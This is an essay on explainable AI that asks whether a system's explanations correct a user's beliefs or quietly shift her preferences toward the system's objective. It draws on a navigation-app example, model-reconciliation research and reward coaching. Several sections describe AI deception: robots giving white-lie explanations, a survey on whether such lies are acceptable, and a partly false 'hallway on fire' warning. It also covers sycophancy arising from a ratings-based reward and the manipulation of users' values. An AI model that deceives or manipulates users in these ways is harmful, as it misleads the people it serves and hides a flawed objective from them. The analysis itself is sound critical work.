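# When AI explanations change what users want instead of correcting the system

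## Two ways to end a disagreement between a user and a machine

Explainable artificial intelligence studies systems that give people reasons for their outputs, such as why a lender's software turned down an application or why a navigation app chose one road over another. People tend to want such reasons when they disagree with the system. An explanation can end the disagreement by telling the user something about the world that she did not know. It can also end it by changing what she wants, so that she accepts a recommendation that did not suit her at first. If the system had the wrong goal, the fault then remains, and she no longer makes the complaint that might have exposed it.

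### The motorway and the coast road

Suppose a driver asks a navigation app for a route to a seaside town. The motorway takes 40 minutes and has no scenery worth the name. The coast road takes 60 minutes and earns 10 points on some scale of scenery. A simple formula turns each route into a single number:

value of a route = −(minutes) + *w* × (scenery points)

The weight *w* is the number of extra minutes a driver would accept for one more point of scenery. This driver has *w* = 3. She would accept 30 extra minutes for the view along the coast, and the coast road takes only 20 minutes longer than the motorway, so she prefers it. With her weight, the coast road scores −30 and the motorway −40. The app uses the same formula with *w* = 1, which gives the coast road −50 and the motorway −40, so it recommends the motorway.

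An objective is a function that assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. AI researchers often call it a reward function. The user's objective is what she wants for its own sake, including how much weight she gives to each thing she cares about. Here it is the formula with *w* = 3. The machine's objective is the quantity its builders made it maximise, here the formula with *w* = 1. The driver and the app have the same minutes and scenery points and differ only in the weight.

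The example's numbers are made up, but the situation is ordinary. According to Google's *How we’re reimagining Maps with Gemini*, Google Maps now tells drivers about the trade-offs of alternate routes, such as a longer trip with less traffic or a faster one with a toll. In *Ask Maps gets more helpful with food ordering and more*, Daniel (2026) also mentions people who use the app to map out a scenic three-hour ride.

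### Why the machine's objective is a stand-in

An app can undervalue the sea without anyone intending it, because nobody can write down everything a driver cares about, let alone the exact weights. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes the general situation. A designer's preferences over outcomes are too complex to codify, so the AI maximises a proxy that only approximates them. Some designers write the proxy by hand, for instance by counting the tests that a piece of code passes. Others record which option people choose from each of many pairs, train a neural network to predict those choices, and derive a reward function from the network. The paper is mainly about the dangers of very capable systems, but Marklund and colleagues grant that most known cases of a machine exploiting a flawed objective have been benign, and that designers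 can typically fix the objective.

The fastest route is a poor guide to what drivers choose. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) compared several objectives with the routes drivers took. An objective that counts only predicted travel time reproduced the driver's entire route on 38.9% of trips. Hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised the figure to 42.8%. The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers preferences from behaviour, to learn an objective from about 110 million recorded trips. The learned objective matched 49.6% of routes. An exact match is a strict test, since one different side street counts as a failure, and the gain was smaller on a measure of overlap between routes, from 0.65 to 0.72. The researchers concede that their learned objective will also contain some rewards that drivers do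 not share.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines a proxy reward as misspecified when it fails to preserve the order in which the true objective ranks the options. A proxy can therefore be inexact without doing any harm. If the app used *w* = 2.5, its number would be wrong for this driver, but it would still rank the coast road first (−35 against −40), as she would on this trip. With *w* = 1, the order flips. Technical papers usually treat the designer's wishes as the true objective, but a designer might be happy with an app that sends everyone down the motorway. The driver cares whether the app's objective gives results that she did not want.

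Chatbots have the same problem, though it is less clear-cut. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, whose training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings stood in for whether an answer had served the user. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more eager to please, to the point of validating doubts and fuelling anger, and the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's early assessment was that the ratings, combined with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt before the release that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the small number of users who tried it liked it.

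### What the user believes and what she wants

The driver's choice depends on her objective and on her picture of the roads and the app. Researchers call such a picture a mental model, a term they borrowed from cognitive psychology. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, define it as a person's internal representation of a system, built up through interaction and shaped by prior knowledge and expectations. People use it to predict what the system will do and to decide what to do themselves, so errors in it can be harmful. In one of their examples, a programmer believes that a coding agent cannot read the files on a project's ignore list, and so may unknowingly send sensitive data to an outside company. They also warn that researchers measure mental models in many incompatible ways, from interviews to drawing exercises, which makes results hard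 to compare.

A user's mental model of a machine includes beliefs about its goals as well as its mechanisms. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (Kambhampati, 2019) uses the term to cover the human's picture of the AI system's goals and capabilities. The driver may assume that the app gives scenery about as much weight as she does. If she learned that it counts a point of scenery as one minute, she would correct that belief about the app's goal, but her own *w* would still be 3.

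In the 1940s, the American philosopher Charles Leslie Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief, where two people hold beliefs that cannot both be true, from disagreement in attitude, where they have wants that cannot both be satisfied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* repeats his example of John, whose mother does not want him to play football because she worries about the dangers. John agrees with her about the dangers but wants to play anyway. More facts about injuries may not settle this, because they already agree about the dangers. Stevenson thought that most moral disputes contain both kinds of disagreement, as when a union and a company differ over a pay rise and also over how far the cost of living has risen.

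The driver and the app are in John's position. They agree about the roads and rank them differently.

### Why systems explain themselves

People ask for explanations mainly to learn. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on how humans explain things to each other, Miller (2018) reports that people ask most often about events they find abnormal or unexpected, and that they want a stable picture they can use for prediction and control. Their questions usually involve a comparison, even if it is unstated. The driver wants to know why the app chose the motorway rather than the coast road, not everything about how it plans routes.

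An honest answer to that question would say that the motorway saves 20 minutes and that the app treats the scenery she would give up as worth only 10. An app that reports only the saving repeats a fact she already knew and leaves out the value it placed on scenery, which decided the route. The omission may suit whoever designed the explanation. Miller points out that an explainer may want to gain trust while the listener wants to understand. He adds that a less likely but more convincing explanation may even be the better one to give if the aim is to get people to act in some positive way.

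The law gives another reason to explain. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a dispute between a customer and Dun & Bradstreet, which had failed to provide meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. According to Malta's Information and Data Protection Commissioner, the court held that whoever is responsible for such a decision must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which of her personal data were used. A reason that merely sounds good would not meet that standard, though the court is unlikely to have had a choice of road in mind.

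In the simplest cases, an explanation gives the user a fact she didn't have. Kambhampati describes a rescue robot searching a building while its human commander follows its progress from elsewhere. Both start with the same map. The robot finds debris across the shortest path, takes another route, and tells the puzzled commander that the path is blocked. Kambhampati calls this kind of explanation model reconciliation, in which the system gives the human information that changes her mental model until the system's plan makes sense to her. The commander and the robot had the same goal throughout, so supplying the missing fact was enough to end the disagreement.

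### Three routes to agreement

The driver and the app can come to agree in at least three ways.

If roadworks had slowed the coast road to 90 minutes and the driver had heard of them, she would have scored it at −60 and chosen the motorway, despite her love of the sea. Any delay of more than 10 minutes would have changed her mind. Given the same news, the app would have scored the coast road at −80.

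Someone might instead reset the app to *w* = 3. The app then scores the coast road at −30 and recommends it, so the driver gets the trip she originally wanted.

The disagreement can also end because the driver's preferences change. If her *w* drops below 2, she will prefer the motorway, even though she has learned nothing new about either road. This might happen if the app keeps describing each trip in minutes saved until she thinks about trips that way too. At *w* = 1, she has fully adopted the machine's objective.

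| What happens | Driver: motorway / coast | App: motorway / coast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | −40 / −30 | −40 / −50 | They disagree |
| Roadworks on the coast road | −40 / −60 | −40 / −80 | Both favour the motorway |
| App reset to *w* = 3 | −40 / −30 | −40 / −30 | Both favour the coast road |
| Driver's *w* falls to 1 | −40 / −50 | −40 / −50 | Both favour the motorway |

The driver accepts the motorway both when there are roadworks and when only the weight in her objective has changed. Judged by her original objective, she gains 20 in the first case, because she takes a trip worth −40 instead of one worth −60. In the second she loses 10, because she takes a trip worth −40 instead of one worth −30. She will not feel this loss, because she no longer judges trips by her old weight. That weight may not be the right standard, since people sometimes change their tastes for good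 reasons.

### Why acceptance does not reveal its cause

The app's log records that the driver accepted the motorway, but she could have done so for many reasons. Let *T* be the number of minutes she believes the coast road takes. She picks the motorway whenever 10*w* is less than *T* − 40. She meets this condition if she believes there are roadworks (30 is less than 50) or if her weight drops to 1 (10 is less than 20). She also meets it if she comes to think that the coast road takes 66 minutes and her weight drops to 2.5, though neither change would be enough alone. The log would be the same if the app had invented the roadworks and she believed it, and Kambhampati notes that a system able to model its user's mind could tell the user white lies.

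Economists know this difficulty well. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski imagined six types of proposer, combining two sets of preferences (one selfish, one fair-minded) with three sets of expectations about which offers the other player would accept. Four of the six types offer exactly half. Two of those four are selfish but expect low offers to be rejected, so an even split does not show whether the proposer cares about fairness.

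Watching more of a person's choices does not always help separate her beliefs from her values. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) shows that when the value of an outcome to a person depends on which state of the world occurs, her choices among the usual kind of gambles cannot determine her beliefs, because a different pairing of beliefs and values would produce the same choices. A driver who avoids the coast road in winter may think fog is likely, or may think it unlikely but mind it a great deal.

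Software that learns from behaviour inherits the ambiguity. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* acknowledges that several reward functions can produce the same trips, and it includes a case where a factual error was corrected as if it were a preference. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a useful road as private property because of a gate that in practice stays open. The learning procedure left the error in place and compensated in the objective, by attaching a large positive reward to the gated stretch. The trips in that study also came from people with navigation switched on, so some of them were presumably already following a suggestion. A learner that treats every such trip purely as evidence of what drivers prefer will mistake some of the app's suggestions for drivers' preferences.

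Manski's remedy is to ask people what they expect, as probabilities, and combine the answers with their choices. We would ask the driver how long she thinks the coast road takes, before and after the explanation, and separately how many minutes a point of scenery is worth to her. A later trip can help too. Once she knows the roadworks are over, she will go back to the coast road if her scenery weight *w* is still 3, and stay on the motorway if it has fallen to 1. A count of accepted recommendations is much the easiest data for a company to collect, but it contains none of this information.

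Which of these changes do explanations cause in practice, and which of them should the people who build and use such systems allow?

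## Explanation as model reconciliation

The rescue robot that told its commander about debris on the shortest path comes from research on automated planning, in which software works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Earlier planners justified their plans mostly in terms of their own model of the task, which helps an expert debug the software but does little for a commander whose map is out of date. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) precisely defined model reconciliation as changing the listener's model so that the robot's plan becomes the best plan in it. The paper also specified exactly what a model contains, so we can check whether an explanation of this kind could change what a person wants as well as what she believes.

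### What a model contains

A planning model has three parts. The domain lists the facts that can be true or false, such as "the block is at location 1", and the available actions. Each action has a cost, preconditions that must hold before the robot can perform it, and effects on the facts. The initial state lists the facts that are true at the start, and the goal lists those that must be true at the end. A plan π then has a cost in a model *M*:

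*C*(π, *M*) = the sum of the costs of its actions if π reaches the goal in *M*, and infinity if it does not

A plan is optimal in a model *M* if no other plan costs less in *M*. The model reconciliation problem consists of the robot's model, the human's approximation of that model, and a plan that is optimal in the robot's model. The robot needs to explain the plan when it is not optimal in the human's approximation, because she can then think of a plan that looks better.

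To compare the two models, Chakraborti and colleagues break each into features. The feature "init-has-f" means that fact f is true at the start, and "goal-has-f" means that the goal requires it. Other features record the preconditions, effects and cost of each action. An edit changes the human's model by adding one feature that the robot's model contains or removing one that it lacks. An explanation is a set of such edits.

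### The robot that must tuck its arm

The running example is Fetch, a mobile robot that can topple over if it drives with its arm out and its torso raised. It has to carry a block from one place to another. In the robot's model, moving requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso, and the "tuck" action does both. The human thinks the robot can move without doing either, and that tucking affects only the arm. Both models also contain a "crouch" action that lowers the torso.

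Suppose every action costs 1. The robot plans to pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down, at a cost of 4. The human expects the same plan without the tuck, at a cost of 3, and wonders what the robot is doing.

The algorithm looks for the smallest explanation with A\* search, a standard method for finding the cheapest path through a network of possibilities. Each possibility here is an entire planning model, and each step between models is one edit. The search goes as follows:

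1. Start with the human's model and no edits.
2. Take the candidate model with the fewest edits and compute the cheapest plan in it.
3. If the robot's plan is equally cheap there, stop and give the human those edits.
4. Otherwise, generate every model that is one permitted edit away, drop any already examined, add the rest to the queue and return to step 2.

To save time, the algorithm first tries edits to actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the human would expect. For Fetch, it has three differences to try, and one is enough.

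| What the robot tells the human | Cost of the robot's plan in her model | Cheapest plan in her model | Explained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3, without tucking | No |
| Tucking also lowers the torso | 4 | 3, without tucking | No |
| Moving requires a lowered torso | Infinite, because the plan fails | 4, crouching instead of tucking | No |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | 4 | 4, the robot's own plan | Yes |

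An explanation is complete if the robot's plan is optimal in the human's edited model, and concise if it contains few edits. The last row of the table is a minimally complete explanation, meaning the shortest complete one.

This explanation is also fragile. If the human later finds out that moving requires a lowered torso, she will conclude that the robot has to tuck and then crouch, because she still believes that tucking affects only the arm. The robot's plan will then look to her as if it would fail. An explanation is monotonic if it stays complete no matter which of the remaining differences between her model and the robot's she learns about later. Telling her that tucking lowers the torso and that moving requires a lowered torso achieves this with two edits.

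A minimally complete explanation therefore leaves some of the human's errors in place, and may rely on them. Chakraborti and colleagues compare this to teaching Newtonian physics in school before relativity. In one set of test problems about a planetary rover, the two models differed in ten ways, and one or two edits to the human's model were enough to explain each plan. Choosing which truths to mention is itself a form of influence, and economists have studied it in detail.

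The search is slow because the algorithm has to solve a new planning problem for every candidate model. On one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds when the models differed in three ways and nearly two hours when they differed in ten.

### What later work relaxed

The 2017 algorithm takes the human's model as given, but in practice nobody has that model written down. *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) relaxes this assumption in several ways. The robot can mark *k* features of the human's model as uncertain, which leaves 2^*k* models she might hold. It can then look for one explanation that works for all of them, which may include things she already knows, or it can ask her questions first and explain less. Searching the possible models together is also faster than handling each separately (292 seconds against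 936 with 16 models). The same method can produce one explanation for several people with different misconceptions.

In *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024), Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues attach a weight to each statement the human may believe. Their explanations are meant to raise the probability she assigns to a conclusion while conflicting as little as possible with what she already believes.

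They also list the assumptions that researchers in this field typically leave unstated. One is that the agent's model describes the task correctly. Sreedharan and colleagues are more careful. They say that the robot's model may be wrong, but that a robot can only explain what it believes. If the model is wrong, they suggest, the robot may have to update it in further dialogue with the human, and methods for such two-way reconciliation now exist. In the basic algorithm, though, all the edits are made to the human's model. These edits must agree with the robot's model, which stops the robot from saying anything it believes is false but offers no protection if the robot is mistaken.

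### Whose goal the edits change

The list of features includes "goal-has-f", so an explanation can edit a goal. Whether this should worry anyone depends on whose goal it is.

*Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) distinguishes three models: the robot's model of the task, the human's own model, which includes her goals and abilities, and her picture of the robot's model. An explanation changes only the last of these. Suppose a commander believes that a robot is looking for survivors, but its operators have set it to photograph structural damage. Correcting her belief about the robot's goal explains why it has gone to an empty stairwell. The correction discloses the robot's objective without changing her own goal, so she can still want it to look for survivors, and she now knows that she should object.

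The paper then sets the human's own model aside to keep the problem simple, which makes her "a passive consumer of the plan". This is reasonable for a study of how to explain a robot's behaviour, but it means the algorithm never checks whether the plan is good by her standards. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) say that an AI agent needs at least a model of the human's tasks and goals, to anticipate her needs, and a model of how she sees the agent, to behave in ways she can understand.

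Goal features also represent only some of a user's wants in this formalism. A plan either reaches the goal or doesn't, so the goal cannot represent a driver's willingness to trade three minutes for a point of scenery. Such trade-offs have to be represented in action costs. If we turn the driver's values from the earlier example into costs, the motorway costs 40 and the coast road 30 in her model, compared with 40 and 50 in the app's. Changing the cost of the coast road in her model from 30 to 50 makes the motorway optimal, so this edit is a complete explanation of the app's recommendation.

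The edit's effect on the driver depends on where the 30 came from. If it was the cost she thought the app was using, she has learned that the app gives scenery less weight than she supposed, and she can still take the coast road. If it was her own cost, the edit has cut her scenery weight from 3 to 1. Roadworks would also have raised her cost for the coast road, but by delaying her rather than by changing how much she values scenery. A cost feature stores only a number, so it does not distinguish minutes of delay from a judgement about what the view is worth.

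By the formalism's definition, an explanation changes only the driver's model of the app, not her own objective. A complete explanation shows that the motorway is the best choice under the app's cost function. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a more ambitious aim, which is for both parties to agree that the plan is the best decision that could have been made. The two aims coincide for the commander and the rescue robot because they share an objective, but they differ for the driver because her objective is not the app's.

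The distinction is easiest to lose when a system gives advice. Sreedharan and colleagues mention decision-support systems, in which the software recommends a plan to a human planner. A navigation app is one example. Because the driver will make the trip and is asking what she should do, a designer may well keep a single model of her and try to make the recommendation optimal in it. That model would contain her own costs. The search would treat each difference between her costs and the app's as an error to correct, and would return a value change whenever that was the shortest way to get her to agree.

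The logical version of the theory makes it easy to treat a preference as a factual belief. Vasileiou and colleagues represent the agent and the human as two sets of statements. An explanation adds statements from the agent's set to the human's and removes any of the human's statements that conflict with them. In one of their examples, the agent holds *a* and "if *a*, then *b*", while the human holds "not *a*". The explanation adds *a* and deletes "not *a*", after which the human can also conclude *b*. Any human statement that contradicts the agent's counts as false from the agent's perspective. This is fine if *a* means "the road is closed", but if it means "the view is not worth 20 minutes", the procedure deletes the driver's opinion as a factual error. Vasileiou and colleagues do not propose this use, but their definition allows it.

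### Changing the plan instead

A robot can also avoid the need for an explanation by doing what the human expects, which researchers call explicable planning. The robot picks a plan that it can carry out and that is close to optimal in the human's model of the robot, even if the plan is worse in the robot's own model.

*Balancing Explicability and Explanations* combines the two approaches. The robot chooses a plan π and an explanation *E* that makes π optimal in the human's edited picture, and among these it minimises

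number of edits in *E* + α × (extra cost of π in the robot's own model)

The constant α sets how much weight the robot gives to plan cost relative to explanation length. In one demonstration, a robot in a damaged building has to photograph a distant spot. With a low α, it clears rubble from a corridor and has to tell its commander about only one change to the map. With a high α, it takes an easier route through a collapsed wall and has to report three changes. In the researchers' experiments, plans that were optimal for the robot cost 5.5 on average and needed 2.5 edits. Compromise plans cost 8.5 and needed one edit. Plans that matched what people expected needed no explanation but cost 16.

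The robot changes its plan, but it isn't giving way to the user, because its goal and costs stay the same and it records the difference between the plans as a loss. It also aims at what she expects, which may not be what she wants. If the driver assumes that the app shares her taste for scenery, an explicable app will send her along the coast. Once she learns that it doesn't, she expects it to choose the motorway, and the app can recommend that route without explanation.

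### Tests with people

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), a follow-up to the 2017 paper with the same main title, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested these explanations in a mock search and rescue task. In the first of two studies, participants played the robot. They saw the true map of a building next to their teammate's outdated one, and marked changes on the outdated map to convince the teammate that a given route was the best. Each participant explained 12 routes. The 12 people who could say as much as they liked mostly listed every difference between the maps. Ten others, told to use as little information as possible, mostly produced minimally complete explanations. Participants generally agreed that map changes were necessary to explain a route, but were less sure that they were enough. Some added notes comparing the cost of the route with that of the alternatives.

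In the second study, 27 participants played the commander and judged whether the robot's routes were optimal or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation they requested. Those who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly judged correctly. Most participants found the explanations helpful, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

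People did not follow the theory closely when deciding whether to ask for an explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues found that participants went without one about 40% of the time when the route was suboptimal on their own map, which is when they should have wanted one. About a third of the time they paid for an explanation of a route that was optimal on their map. The researchers suggest that people are imperfect planners and that the scoring made some of them cautious.

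These small studies give reasonable evidence that people can use a few map corrections to understand a route, but no evidence about people who disagree with the robot over what makes a route good. Participants and the robot differed only over the map, and the scoring rewarded all participants for applying the same standard of optimality. The rise in trust is also hard to interpret. The researchers had warned participants of a 400-point penalty for approving a route that could not be carried out, but no such route appeared in the study, so the rise in trust is little evidence of whether participants would have noticed one.

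### White lies

Chakraborti and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that a robot could deceive people if designers dropped the rule that edits must agree with the robot's own model. A false edit may be shorter than any true one. Without the rule, the driver's app could always justify the motorway by inventing roadworks. If the rule holds and both parties agree on each route's minutes and scenery, the app can make its recommendation look optimal only by revealing how it weighs the two.

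Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, what they thought of such lies. Participants imagined two teammates searching a building after an earthquake. One asks why the other is taking such a roundabout route. A true explanation would have to mention several piles of rubble, while a false claim that one door is blocked would satisfy the teammate at once. Participants rated the acceptability of the lie on a five-point scale. Forty-nine imagined talking to a human teammate, 50 judged a robot talking to a human, and 48 imagined that their own teammate was a robot.

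Support for lying was strongest, at about 60%, when the listener was a robot. The researchers then asked participants to suppose that the teammate would probably find out. Opinion remained favourable on balance only in the group with a robot listener, not in the two with a human listener. Across all the survey's scenarios, which included other kinds of misleading behaviour, people tended to be clearly for or against. They judged a robot that misled a human much as they judged a human who did so.

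Participants were happier with the statement that the left and right blocks of the building did not connect in the upper part of the map, which was true but had played no part in the choice of route. Only 15% objected to giving this reason to a human teammate. The statement would still pass the rule about agreeing with the robot's model.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati conclude that the public is, at least in the abstract, positive about lying for the greater good. Their survey gives limited support for this when robots lie to people, because the highest approval was for lies told to a machine, nobody answered as the person who had been deceived, and the teammates in the story had the same goal. The researchers stress that lying may be useful to a machine even when its goal is exactly right, so they treat the problem as largely separate from misaligned values. But they add that companies are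 likely to sell devices with a built-in tendency to maximise the maker's profit, which may conflict with what the customer expects. Lies justified by the greater good may then serve the maker's interests instead.

### Reward coaching

Some researchers say their explanations repair the person's reward function, which sounds much more like changing what she wants. In *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning*, Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes built a robot that watches a human partner, infers which reward function she seems to be following, and tells her what is missing from it.

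In one illustration, a person moves around a grid with a reward of 10 in one corner and 100 in another. The robot considers each combination of rewards she might know about and works out how a rational person with that knowledge would move. If she heads for the 10, the robot infers that she probably doesn't know about the 100. It then weighs whether telling her would help enough to justify interrupting her. To decide what to say, it simulates how she would act if she knew about one more reward, and picks the reward that would help her most to know about.

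They tested the method on a version of Sudoku with colours in place of numbers, which participants solved together with an industrial robot arm. If the robot predicted that a player's chosen colour would lead to failure, it spoke up before she placed it. It told some players only that they were about to fail, and told others why as well.

Here the robot corrected a mistake about the task. A Sudoku has fixed rules, and a player who is about to break one doesn't disagree about how the puzzle should end. In their method, Tabrez and colleagues assume that the robot fully knows the task's true reward function, and that a partner who plays badly has a "misinformed understanding of the task".

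Their later work applies the idea to people leaving a burning building. Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes (2025), in *Single-shot policy explanation to improve task performance via semantic reward coaching*, write the effect of advice as a sum:

*R*-updated(*s*) = *R*-initial(*s*) + *U*(*s*)

Here *s* is a situation, such as standing in a certain corridor, *R*-initial is the reward the person attaches to it, and *U* is the change the advice makes to that reward. She then acts to maximise the updated reward. The advice succeeds if her new behaviour scores above an expert-set threshold on a target reward function. In the fire, a large negative *U* for a corridor means that the corridor is burning. Hearing this doesn't change her goal of getting out alive. In the terms used for the driver, the advice is a factual update, although it is represented mathematically as a change in reward.

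Some of these updates are partly false. *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation* (Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes, 2021), an earlier version of the work, considers a robot that says "the center hallway is on fire" when only parts of the hallway are. The listener then believes in some fires that do not exist, but still takes the best way out. The exaggeration has a sensible purpose, since a visitor who does not know the building can act on "the north half is on fire" more easily than on the name of a conference room. But the method scores the statement by the behaviour it produces, so it penalizes a falsehood only if it sends the listener the wrong way.

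The formula would work just as well if *U* changed a preference, because success depends only on the target reward function, not on the person's initial one. That is harmless when both parties want her out of the building. But if the target is the app's objective, lowering the driver's scenery weight to 1 would count as successful coaching.

The original coaching method would misread her in a different way. It assumes that people either know about a reward or do not, so it cannot represent someone who knows about it but weights it differently. Suppose the app coaches her using its own formula as the true reward function. When she turns onto the coast road, the app infers that she knows about the scenery but not the time, because by its weights a driver who knew about both would have taken the motorway. It tells her that the coast road takes 20 minutes longer, but she already knew that and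 stays on the coast road.

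## How explaining differs from persuading and manipulating

Suppose two drivers switch from the coast road to the motorway after hearing an AI's explanation. One has learned of roadworks on the coast road, and the other no longer cares about seeing the sea. A coaching method that looks only at behaviour gives both the same score. To tell the cases apart, we have to ask whether the explanation changed what the driver believes or what she wants. Whether it manipulated her is a separate question, which depends on how the change came about.

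### Five effects of an explanation

Suppose the driver again starts with a scenery weight of 3 and is choosing between a 40-minute motorway and a 60-minute coast road worth 10 points of scenery. An explanation can affect her in at least five ways.

A factual update changes what she believes about the world, as the news of roadworks did.

Disclosing the objective lets her know what the app maximises. Her own scores for the two routes stay the same, so she still drives along the coast, but she can now judge unfamiliar roads better. Suppose the app rejects a scenic road she doesn't know that takes 20 minutes longer than the motorway. If she thought the app used her weight of 3, she would conclude that the road had fewer than 7 points of scenery, because 7 points would justify 21 extra minutes. Once she knows the app's weight is 1, she can conclude only that the road has fewer than 20 points,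 so it may well be worth the detour.

An explanation can also teach her about her own tastes. The app might point out that she rated her last five scenic trips poorly. She had thought her weight was 3 but realises it was about 1.5 all along, so she corrects her estimate of her objective without changing the objective itself.

A shift in weights changes the objective itself. She still cares about time and scenery, but the weight she gives one of them has actually fallen, say from 3 to 1.

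Finally, an explanation can change what she values for its own sake. Suppose the app justifies its routes with an efficiency score. She ignores the score at first, but later wants to keep it high as an end in itself. If only the motorway gets a good score, and a good score is worth 15 minutes to her, she takes the motorway even though the weight she gives scenery is still 3.

| Effect | What changes | Her scores: motorway / coast | Her choice |
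|---|---|---|---|
| Factual update | Expected time on the coast road, from 60 to 90 minutes | −40 / −60 | Motorway |
| Disclosure of the objective | Her belief about the app's weight | −40 / −30 | Coast |
| Learning about her own tastes | Her estimate of her weight, from 3 to 1.5 | −40 / −45 | Motorway |
| Shift in weights | Her actual weight, from 3 to 1 | −40 / −50 | Motorway |
| Change in what she values for its own sake | A new term, worth 15, for the efficiency score | −25 / −30 | Motorway |

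In practice, it is hard to tell whether someone has discovered a taste or acquired one. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, imagines Zaire, an online marketer who has no plans for children. As her 30th birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why and tries to ignore them, but begins to doubt her decision. Klenk thinks the advertisers are manipulating her. They may have given her a wish for children or made her notice one she already had, and either would probably feel to her like finding out what she wants.

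### Derived and basic preferences

Many preferences depend on beliefs. A driver who prefers the motorway because she believes roadworks will delay her on another route has a derived preference. It follows from that belief and her wish for a quick and pretty trip. A basic preference is for something she wants for its own sake. Correcting a false belief removes the reason for a derived preference based on it, but facts don't bear as directly on a basic preference.

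The scenery weight itself may be partly derived. Suppose she likes the view, but also believes that it relaxes her. We can then split the weight:

*w* = *a* + *s* × *r*

Here *a* is the number of minutes she would give up for a point of scenery valued for its own sake, *r* is the relaxation she expects from that point, and *s* is the number of minutes she would give up for a unit of relaxation. If *a* = 1, *s* = 2 and *r* = 1, her weight *w* is 3. If the app shows her good evidence that sea views do nothing for her stress, *r* drops to 0 and *w* drops to 1. She now agrees with the app completely, but she still wants the same things for their own sake, and just as much. A fall in *w* is a value change only if *a* or *s* has fallen.

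Ordinary persuasion often works on derived preferences. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, describe a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work late in summer. She argues that shoppers stay out later on long evenings, so late shifts should bring in more commission. The team already wanted to earn money, and she gives them a reason to think working late will help them do so.

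Beliefs and basic wants are less clearly separated in real people than in the formula. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) warn in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that an AI system's internal model of a person may not separate her preferences from her beliefs. An instruction to change only her beliefs would then be hard to carry out or check.

### Explanation and persuasion

An explanation gives someone information or reasoning that helps her understand why something happened or why a system made a recommendation. It succeeds if she understands, whereas persuasion succeeds only if she changes her mind or her behaviour. If the driver learns that the app gives scenery little weight and takes the coast road anyway, the explanation has worked, but any attempt to persuade her to follow the app's route has failed. A single sentence can both explain and persuade.

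Writers use "persuasion" in a broad and a narrow sense. Susser and colleagues reserve the word for rational persuasion, changing someone's mind by giving reasons she can reflect on and evaluate. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) defines it more broadly, as influence that appeals to a person's thinking or decision-making in a way she could in principle resist. This definition includes both rational persuasion and manipulation. It suits experiments better, because people and AI systems told to change someone's opinion are likely to mix the two.

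According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts often define manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without her full awareness or understanding. Philosophers disagree about whether this definition is right.

### What makes influence manipulative

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) begins with an example in which Irving has run out of good reasons to give his friend Tonya. He might charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his plan, make her feel guilty, nag her, or make her doubt her own judgement. People call all of these manipulation, but it is not obvious what they have in common.

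One answer is that manipulation bypasses reason. The clearest example would be a subliminal advertisement that made people buy a drink without any thought, if such advertisements worked. Almost nothing Irving might try would bypass reason so completely, since Tonya can still deliberate when she feels guilty. But if every non-rational influence counts as manipulation, then graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking and a smart suit at a job interview count too. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds that people usually accept what a credible source tells them without deliberating. A driver does this whenever she trusts the app's travel times, so even a plain factual update would bypass her reason. The account also has trouble with lies. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) holds that deception always circumvents rational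 decision-making, but a driver who believes in invented roadworks may reason well from a false premise.

Susser and colleagues argue instead that manipulation is hidden influence. Suppose you love martinis but worry about your weight, and you plan an evening of drinking even though you agree it is a bad idea. Your friends post articles about the calories in alcohol where they know you will see them, and you decide not to drink. Even if the articles are accurate and the decision is good by your own standards, Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation because you did not know your friends were steering you.

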